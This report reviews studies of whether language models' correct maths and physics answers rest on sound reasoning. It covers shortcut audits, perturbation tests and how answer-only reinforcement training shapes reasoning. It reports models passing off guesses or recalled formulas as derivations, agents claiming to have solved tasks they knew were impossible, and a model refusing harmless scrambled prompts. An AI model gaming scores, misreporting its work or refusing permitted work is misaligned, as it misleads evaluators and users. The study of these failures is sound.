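The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of that rise comes from the choice of models. Only strong models attempted the textbook problems, while weak ones such as GPT-4.1 also attempted the harder sets. For the strongest current version in each model family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

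Difficulty alone doesn't explain the flag rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, and 42% on the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole-number answers are easier to guess and check than the formulas many physics problems ask for.

These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers. A hacked solution raises a benchmark score only when its answer is correct, so the hacked share of correct answers is more useful. Removing those answers from the score gives what Ren and colleagues call derivation-adjusted accuracy, their version of sound accuracy. The table shows six of their 11 models on the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems.

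| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third after the adjustment. GPT-4.1 has by far the largest hacked share, but its level gap is only 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5, because GPT-4.1 had so few correct answers. The ranking is approximate because the judging panel needed a unanimous vote to flag solutions by its own members, including Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7, which favours those models, and because the judges' other errors affect every row.

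### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues tested whether the models would have derived these answers without a shortcut by giving GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same hard problems with five different instructions. The standard instruction is to solve the problem step by step. "Ban-list" names the forbidden shortcuts, and "necessity" requires proof that no other answer is possible. "Guardrail" explains how the solution will earn credit and permits exhaustive enumeration where the problem calls for it. "Pre-commit" requires the model to name its method before it starts and then label each key step as derived or guessed.

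| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Flagged solutions | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

All four anti-shortcut instructions let the model reply that it can't solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, a model that has only a guess might present the guess as a derivation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lets models abstain for the same reason, but reports that open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained, so the option may work only with stronger models.

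Pre-commit, the strictest instruction, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Hacked answers account for 4.8 of those points, and answers that the judges accepted as properly derived account for the other 3.4. Nearly all of the 3.4-point loss comes from Claude Opus 4.7, whose derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 lost 1.1 points and Gemini 0.6. Claude abstained on 23.5% of the problems, apparently including some that it could solve. The three milder instructions removed between a third and a half of the credit from hacked answers and left derivation-adjusted accuracy almost unchanged.

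Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. On competition maths, it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity instruction, so the models could derive some of those answers. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it stayed flat, and the models mostly abstained instead.

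In the experiment, the same expert labels shaped both the instructions and the judges, so a model that follows the instructions will tend to write in the style that the judges accept. Ren and colleagues found that an early judge passed some recalled answers because the text around them read like analysis. Some of the drop in flagged solutions may therefore reflect better presentation.

### False steps that do no harm

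Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements instead of shortcuts. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained at least one false statement. They then worked out how each error affected the argument.

In eight cases, the model made the error while exploring or corrected it later. One model claimed that a rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and used *d* from then on. Seven errors were in side remarks, such as a wrong description of a wave's phase in a problem that asked only for its amplitude. Another seven were calculation mistakes that couldn't change the result. In one, the model used a wrong factor, but the factor could only be +1 or −1 and appeared twice, so the two copies multiplied to one.

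In the remaining two cases, the model reached the correct answer by luck. One question was, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as a pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

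The unsound share of correct answers is 1.3% if only the two lucky cases count, 5.8% if the harmless miscalculations count too, and 16% if any false statement disqualifies a solution. With a sample this small, the true rate for lucky cases could be as high as 5%. Yeadon and colleagues warn that they could see the reference answers when they assigned the final labels, which may have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss.

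*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps which statements in a trace support which conclusions, also reports that most false steps are harmless, meaning that the model doesn't use them to derive the final answer. For some models, harmless errors were much more common on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on AIME, a maths competition with numerical answers. A model can write a molecule's formula incorrectly and still pick the right option from a short list.

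*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) shows that the share of correct answers counted as unsound depends heavily on the standard used. It covers 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems, all from one model whose training rewarded only final answers. Of the steps in those solutions, 94.6% were logically valid. Each solution had about 50 steps, so the average solution contained nearly three invalid ones. Yet in 89.4% of the solutions, the final answer followed from statements the model had already established. A grader who rejects any solution with an invalid step could fail most of this set, while one who checks only whether the final answer follows from established statements would fail about a tenth.

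The strength of the model also matters. *Not What You Meant* (2026) compares the reasoning behind correct answers to logic questions with the output of a solver. Three frontier models never contradicted the solver when their reasoning traces made a checkable claim. Smaller models often gave the correct answer without the reason for it. For some questions, the answer depends on noticing that a set of rules has no consistent solution. A Qwen model stated that there was no consistent solution in only one of its 23 correct answers, and Llama 3 in none of its 25.

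### Why the two audits differ

Much of the difference comes from the subject. On the problems used to test the instructions, about 16% of correct answers under the standard prompt were hacked. The share was 21% in maths but only 5.2% in physics, the subject Yeadon and colleagues studied. The models did hack some physics problems, but the formulas they asserted were usually wrong and earned no credit. The fairest comparison is therefore between 5.2% and 1.3%.

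The definitions could explain much of the rest. In one of Ren and colleagues' problems, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck, wrote that it remembered the curve to be a parabola, and added a two-line justification. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem tests the derivation. Yeadon and colleagues' rubric allows missing proofs, so the solution would pass if the two-line justification contained nothing false. Formula guessing makes up two thirds of physics hacks, so the treatment of missing proofs could matter a great deal. Yeadon and colleagues are stricter in another respect, since they record slips that Ren and colleagues wouldn't count as hacks.

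The choice of questions probably lowered Yeadon and colleagues' figure further. They removed questions that were ill-posed or needed only recall, and corrected wrong reference answers. The models answered 65% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 28% of Ren and colleagues' physics problems, so they had less need to guess. Yeadon and colleagues also marked answers more strictly, requiring the precision that the problem warrants. Ren and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the reference answer, which gives credit to some rough estimates.

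The prompts differed too. Yeadon and colleagues told the models to be thorough, number every step and perform one logical operation per step. The experiment with forbidden shortcuts shows that instructions can change how often models hack. Because the prompt, the questions and the definition all differed between the two studies, comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

### Earlier audits and smaller models

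Audits from 2025 found unsound reasoning behind correct answers much more often. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, asked mathematics graduate students to mark solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had written to 146 competition problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the students judged only 39.7% of the solutions sound, so about half of the correct answers (58 of 117) had sound solutions. The models answered 13 of the 31 International Mathematical Olympiad problems correctly, but none of those solutions was sound.

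A single logical gap or unjustified conclusion made a solution unsound, a standard close to that of a written proof. In the full set, which also includes 58 proof problems, the main fault was a logical fallacy in about 60% of flawed solutions and a guess in 34%.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar standard to 200 new olympiad-level problems. In some, the model must find the largest or smallest constant for which an inequality holds. In others, it must choose the sign that belongs between two expressions. A program can check both kinds of answer, but justifying one takes most of the reasoning a proof would need. Four model judges look for missing steps, miscalculations, unjustified rounding and conclusions drawn from a few examples. A solution counts only if its answer is correct and all four judges pass it. o1 scored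 62.5% on answers alone but 8.0% by this measure, and Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% and 6.0%.

Missing justification was the most common fault. Averaged over 29 models, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and only 6.8% had a miscalculation. A competent reader could fill some of those gaps. The 60% of solutions that relied on examples had a more serious problem, because adding detail would not make their arguments valid. For instance, a model might conclude that an inequality holds for all positive numbers because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. Judge error probably lowered the scores somewhat, since one false alarm was enough to fail a solution. The judges agreed well with human labels overall, but the one for miscalculations was right only 71% of the time.

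Answer accuracy predicted the stricter overall score poorly. The IneqMath leaderboard uses the same problems and has no entries later than August 2025. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on it, 76.0%, but an overall score of 8.0%. GPT-5 has an answer accuracy of 66.5% and an overall score of 47.0%.

The worst figure comes from geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and let it attempt each problem 16 times. For each of 195 problems that it answered correctly at least once, they chose one solution with the correct answer and had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning without telling it whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 judged 12 of the solutions supported, 181 refuted and two uncertain. Common faults included made-up relations and the use of theorems whose conditions the problem didn't meet.

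About 12% of the refutations depended on facts that the written description of the diagram didn't establish. Even if GPT-5.4 was wrong about all of those, only 34 of the 195 solutions, or 17%, would be supported. Yue and Qu caution that the result applies to the solutions they selected and doesn't estimate how common valid reasoning is. It also can't be generalized to leading models, because the model that wrote the solutions was right on only 24% of single attempts. At least one of its 16 attempts was right on 69% of problems. Repeated attempts give a weak model more chances to reach the right number by accident, so a forecast based on the best of many attempts may include more unsound answers than one based on single attempts.

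### When a shortcut is a capability

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before in Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath set of extremely difficult maths problems. The model apparently did so by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Many people would call this shortcut good research, and it broke no rule, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web and look up papers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone. Both solutions were valid, but Pantone noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

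One such problem changes a Tier 4 score by only about two points, since the tier had 48 problems at the time. Errors in the problems may have mattered more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

The preprint raises a serious objection to counting hacks. Mathematicians and scientists routinely look up results, run numerical searches and test candidates. The intended method may reflect only what the problem's writer happened to know, and an auditor who insists on it would penalise a model for using literature the writer didn't know. Many forecasts are about what AI will be able to accomplish, and for that purpose a correct solution counts however the model found it.

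Ren and colleagues' own data support this view in one respect. Their figures imply that 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's hacked solutions were correct, compared with 42% of its clean ones. Blind guesses would be unlikely to match the accuracy of derivations, so the shortcuts must draw on real knowledge. For GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, only 7% of hacked solutions were correct.

Ren and colleagues reply that hacking exists only where a problem is meant to test a derivation. Under their definition, a model may use any method that experts consider legitimate, and it may cite and apply an established theorem. GPT-5.4 Pro's use of the preprint might therefore count as clean. They advise against auditing subjects where questions are meant to test recall. When they tried an early judge on general knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, which they treat as a misuse of the audit. For the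 remaining hacked answers, they cite the experiment that forbade shortcuts, in which the models mostly abstained on the hardest problems. A score that includes those answers therefore overstates the models' ability to derive results.

That reply succeeds for a benchmark meant to measure derivation, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts are useless. They are valuable to a forecaster if they would also work on the tasks in the forecast. Searching for primes works wherever there is a product to check against, and the thallium guess is useful only if someone can check it later. A literature search works if somebody has published the key step. GPT-5.4 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, solved none of the problems in FrontierMath's separate open set, where there was no known solution to find.

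Ren and colleagues' third test therefore matters most for a forecast of sound reasoning, because it checks whether the reasoning establishes the answer. They don't report how many hacks fail it. Some hacks, like the prime search, are conclusive, so the hacked share can't be used directly as the unsound share. But guessed formulas and answers make up more than two thirds of the hacks in each subject, which suggests that many hacks lack adequate support.

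Unproven assumptions can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Epoch reports that the person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. When he came across the problem in his own research, he had to attempt the proof, and he found that the truth was more subtle.

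## Do correct answers survive when the problem is altered?

Perturbation tests are based on the idea that a method that works on a problem should keep working after any change that leaves the method valid. Researchers make four main kinds of change, and the table shows each one applied to the same school problem. The original and final versions are adapted from Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*.

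| Change | Problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zaid earns $6,000. He spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700. How much is left? | $800 |
| New numbers | He earns $7,200. | $1,100 |
| Irrelevant text | His daughter spends $100 of her money on books. | $800 |
| Different method needed | His donation equals a quarter of what he has left at the end. | $1,040 |
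| No solution | He donates three quarters of the rest. | He has only $500 left, so he can't give her $700. |

The original steps still work for the new salary and for the version with the books. In the books version, though, a model that turns every number into an operation would subtract the $100 and answer $700. When the donation depends on the final amount, the original steps give the wrong answer, $800, and the model has to solve x = 2,000 − 700 − x/4 instead. In the last version, correct arithmetic gives −$200, so the model has to detect that the result makes no sense.

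Strong models now solve problems with changed numbers or added irrelevant text almost as well as the originals. They still have trouble when a problem is made impossible, and there is less evidence on how current models perform when the change calls for a different method.

### New numbers

In 2024 many researchers suspected that models had memorised GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, written by people and matched to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance.

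Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models' scores barely fell. These models may have seen the old problems too, but Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems of this difficulty anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

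In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a starker case in a small model, MetaMath-13B. It solved 32% of the competition problems from a public training set, but only 5% of those from the matching test set. It solved 7% of the training problems after they were slightly changed.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell from 87% to 79% for Gemma2-9B, a small open model, but only from 95.0% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. They took the drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. However, their significance test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, when a score near 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. They concede that the drops aren't significant under a test that accounts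 for this error.

Altering the questions now lowers accuracy only slightly, even for a cheap model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from *GSM-Symbolic*, and the model scored 1.3 points lower on the altered ones.

### Solving every version

Average accuracy can stay the same while the model solves different problems each time. Suppose researchers make two variants of each of 100 problems, and a model gets these results:

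| Number of problems | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |

Average accuracy doesn't drop, but the model solved only 70 problems in all three versions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls it a "flip" when a model solves the original and fails the variant. Each variant here has 10 flips, which the average hides because 10 other problems went from wrong to right. With Claude Haiku 4.5, about 1.8% of problems flipped but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so roughly 0.5% must have gone from wrong to right.

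Careless slips also reduce consistency, so low consistency doesn't prove that a model lacks a method. A model that slips at random on a tenth of all questions would solve the original and both variants for 73% of problems (0.9³) if each problem had two variants, but would solve all six versions for only 53% if each had five. Researchers can measure this effect by asking the unaltered question several times. Forecasters also need to keep the number of variants fixed when comparing consistency between generations of models.

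*ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could solve five variants of each question consistently. GPT-4o wrote a program to solve each question, chose new numbers and reworded the question to fit them. The program then computed the reference answers. When GPT-4o was tested on these variants, its accuracy on GSM8K questions fell from 93.7% to 75.7%. For the questions it had originally answered correctly, it solved 79.5% of the variants, but it solved all five variants for only 58.8% of those questions. If it had failed each variant independently at the same rate, it would have solved all five for about 32% of the questions (0.795⁵), so its failures were concentrated in certain questions.

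Some of those questions were probably faulty. Human checkers found errors in 8 of 100 GSM8K cases, including programs with the wrong logic and quantities that had become negative. That error rate is too low to explain an 18-point drop. But the same model lost almost nothing on *GSM-Symbolic*, whose makers checked samples from every template by hand and kept the numbers close to the originals. Awkward numbers in the automatically generated variants may therefore explain some of the difference.

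### Irrelevant and scrambled text

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the small ones and answered 185. On problems with added details like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

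Some of these mistakes are debatable. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models excluded the donated items from the cost. Mirzadeh and colleagues count that as an error, but a person might also assume the questioner mentioned the donation for a reason.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested newer models on altered versions of the same 100 original problems. Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score from 98.0% to 96.6% and didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score at all. (The scores on altered problems give more weight to bigger changes.) The new distractions were milder, since GPT-4o-mini lost 21 points on them and about 38 on the 2024 set. Even so, o4-mini's loss of about one point is far smaller than o1-preview's 15. On the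 unaltered problems, o4-mini scored 98% and o1-preview 96%, so a forecaster who tracked only that score would have missed most of the improvement.

Scrambling a problem's text makes it harder to read without changing the mathematics. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, such as running the text up and down the columns of a grid, and told the models how to decode them. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model.

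Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attack. These refusals were scored as failures, but they aren't evidence of bad mathematics. Responses that reached 32,000 tokens also counted as failures, and decoding the text uses some of those tokens. The drops for open models may therefore come from a mix of trouble reading the text, running out of tokens and making mathematical mistakes.

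*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found a similar effect of size when models were asked to complete a half-finished solution containing a planted arithmetic error. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without the error and 99% with it.

### When the old method stops working

A model can pass all of these tests by recognising a type of problem and applying the usual method. Huang and colleagues tested whether models check that the method still applies. Twelve PhD students altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The simple change left the original method valid, while the hard change altered about as little of the text but required a different method.

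| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. In the original version, the goal is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore be chosen second, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three only had to be consecutive and gave the original answer, 1/12. It solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts.

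Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions are also more difficult, so a model that reasons soundly might still do worse on them. When they read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems whose easier versions it could solve, they attributed 40% to memorised methods or answers. The rest had other causes, such as miscalculations and missed cases. They found better evidence of misapplied methods when they showed models the original problem and its solution before the hard version, because this sometimes lowered accuracy without making the problem harder.

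Newer results on this kind of change are less systematic. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that altered olympiad-style problems can still lower the accuracy of frontier models. But its examples are selected and mix several kinds of change, so they can't show how often current models misapply a familiar method.

### Problems with no answer

Ma and colleagues built 1,129 pairs of problems to test whether models notice impossible conditions. Each pair has a sound original and a flawed version. The flaws include missing information, contradictions and false assumptions. A model judge gave full marks to responses that identified and explained the flaw, and half marks to partial or vague explanations.

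| Model | Accuracy on originals | Score on flawed versions | Same score, only where the model solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 26.7% | 27.6% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the models didn't miss flaws merely because the mathematics was too hard. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained specifically for mathematics, solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o but noticed far fewer flaws. Reasoning models did best, though they sometimes got stuck. In one response to the problem about Zaid, the model kept reconsidering for more than 14,000 tokens.

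Golsefid found that models flag missing information far more often than impossible premises. All four models flagged missing information 92% to 95% of the time. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time. In the other cases, they usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest model at solving the ordinary problems, flagged impossible premises 47% of the time.

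The prompt may have contributed to those low rates of 7% to 8%, because it told models to return a final number in a fixed format. A model can follow that instruction when the arithmetic still works, but not easily when a quantity is missing. Ma and colleagues found that better prompts helped models detect flaws, so these models might do better if asked to check the question first.

Whether a model should always refuse is also debatable. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several solutions, one for each set of conditions that fit together. If Zaid skips the gift to his daughter, he has $500 left, and if he borrows to pay for it, he ends up $200 in debt. A model that explains the shortfall and answers −$200 has understood the problem better than one that refuses without giving a reason. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics,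 takes account of this by including flawed questions that were rejected during quality control and giving credit on them only if the model says what is wrong.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a study of coding agents that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reports that a model can recognise that a task is impossible and still claim to have solved it. This fault would never show up in the score on a benchmark where every problem has an answer.

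### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about what such drops mean began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. They altered puzzles by making them bigger. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination, recounts that reasoning models did well on small puzzles but much worse beyond about eight disks, and that the models wrote fewer tokens on puzzles that were too big for them. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a breakdown in reasoning.

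A bigger puzzle also needs a longer answer, because *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical model that uses ten tokens per move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

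Output limits can explain failures at 15 disks, since the models of the time couldn't write that much. They can't explain failures at 8 or 10 disks, but small slips could. Accuracy would collapse between 8 and 12 disks even if the model followed the right method throughout and was equally reliable on every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried to remove the length problem by asking models for a program that prints the moves. In a preliminary test with 15 disks, models including o3 and Claude Opus 4 were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This result does not establish the paper's conclusion that their reasoning was intact, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have recalled.

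Shojaee and colleagues replied that models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, on either Hanoi or a less familiar puzzle in which checkers jump over each other. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method. That is compatible with the comment's result, because a model may be able to state a procedure and still be unable to execute a thousand steps of it without running code. This weakness matters to a forecast if the task requires long unaided working, and much less if the model can run its own code.

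Later tests also suggest that models have trouble with long working. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and labelled it solved at step 63, though the solution takes 127 moves. The model was far from an output limit. Golikov and colleagues had models solve several unrelated maths problems in one response and marked only the last. All five open models did worse than when they solved a problem alone, while GPT-5.4 and the other proprietary models held up better. The weak results come from small or open models, so they don't show that the leading models of late 2026 would still fail at Hanoi.

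The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs, the boat was too small for any solution to exist, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have been marked wrong. Shojaee and colleagues responded by limiting their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve.

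Neither output limits nor rare slips can explain that failure, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 11 moves with 99% probability. The comment's explanation is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Hanoi the next move is always easy to work out, while other puzzles require searching through alternatives. If so, the failure on the short River Crossing puzzle is better evidence of weak planning in 2025 models than the collapse on Hanoi.

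## Can training raise accuracy while the written reasoning gets worse?

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. If that training also made the written reasoning worse, accuracy would overstate progress more with each generation. In experiments on small open models, accuracy rose on many tasks while the written reasoning came to matter less to the answer or became harder for another model to use. But in a training run where researchers tracked the validity of the reasoning, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning went up.

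### How answers earn rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
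3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that solution's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the solutions with positive advantages and less likely to write those with negative ones.

Suppose a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model might write these four solutions:

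| Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 changes plus 2 days makes 4; 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day; 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The second solution adds two numbers that it should multiply, and it gets the right answer only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Training still reinforces it as strongly as the first. Training discourages the third solution as strongly as the fourth, although the third makes no false step and only stops a day early. If all four solutions had reached the right answer by adding instead of multiplying, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, warn that rewarding flawed traces may harm a model's performance on other problems.

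### Why sound reasoning may spread anyway

The lucky rule fails on most other problems. If the question covered three days, the rule would give 15 masks instead of 18. Sound reasoning works across problems, so over many of them it should earn more reward even though nobody checks the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

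Let *p* be the share of traces with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. The average reward is then

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound traces: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

unsound traces: −*p*(α − β)/σ

As long as sound traces give the right answer more often than unsound ones (α > β), sound traces have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative one. Suppose 20% of traces are sound and always give the right answer, while unsound traces give it 25% of the time. Accuracy is then 40%, and the average advantage is about +1.22 for sound traces and −0.31 for unsound ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound traces.

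The theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger share of correct answers will be sound, because β can change too. In this example, an unsound trace has an advantage of +1.22 if its answer is right and −0.82 if it is wrong, so training also favours unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose training raises the share of sound traces from 20% to 30% and β from 25% to 60%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 72%, but the sound share of correct answers falls from 50% to about 42%. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training removes misleading associations, but they acknowledge that training could reinforce any biases that lead a model to right answers by coincidence.

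The model also chooses an approach before it is clear whether the reasoning will succeed. Suppose every derivation it completes is sound, but it completes only 30% of those it starts, while its guesses are right 40% of the time. Starting a derivation then earns less reward on average than guessing. Something similar may happen on hard problems. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's hacked solutions were correct about as often as its clean ones, so rewarding correct answers would do little to encourage it to derive them.

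### Do the steps stay valid?

Before today's reasoning models existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared answer-based and step-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. For answer-based training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with correct answers. For step-based training, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each trained model.

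| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarding correct answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The mask problem comes from this experiment. The model trained on answers worked out the correct figure of six masks a day, then doubled it because "there are 2 days in a day".

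The first two models had similar accuracy, but the one trained on answers made reasoning errors nearly twice as often. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. When an error counted only if both raters objected, the error rate was 7.9% for the answer-trained model and 4.8% for the imitation-trained model. When one objection was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

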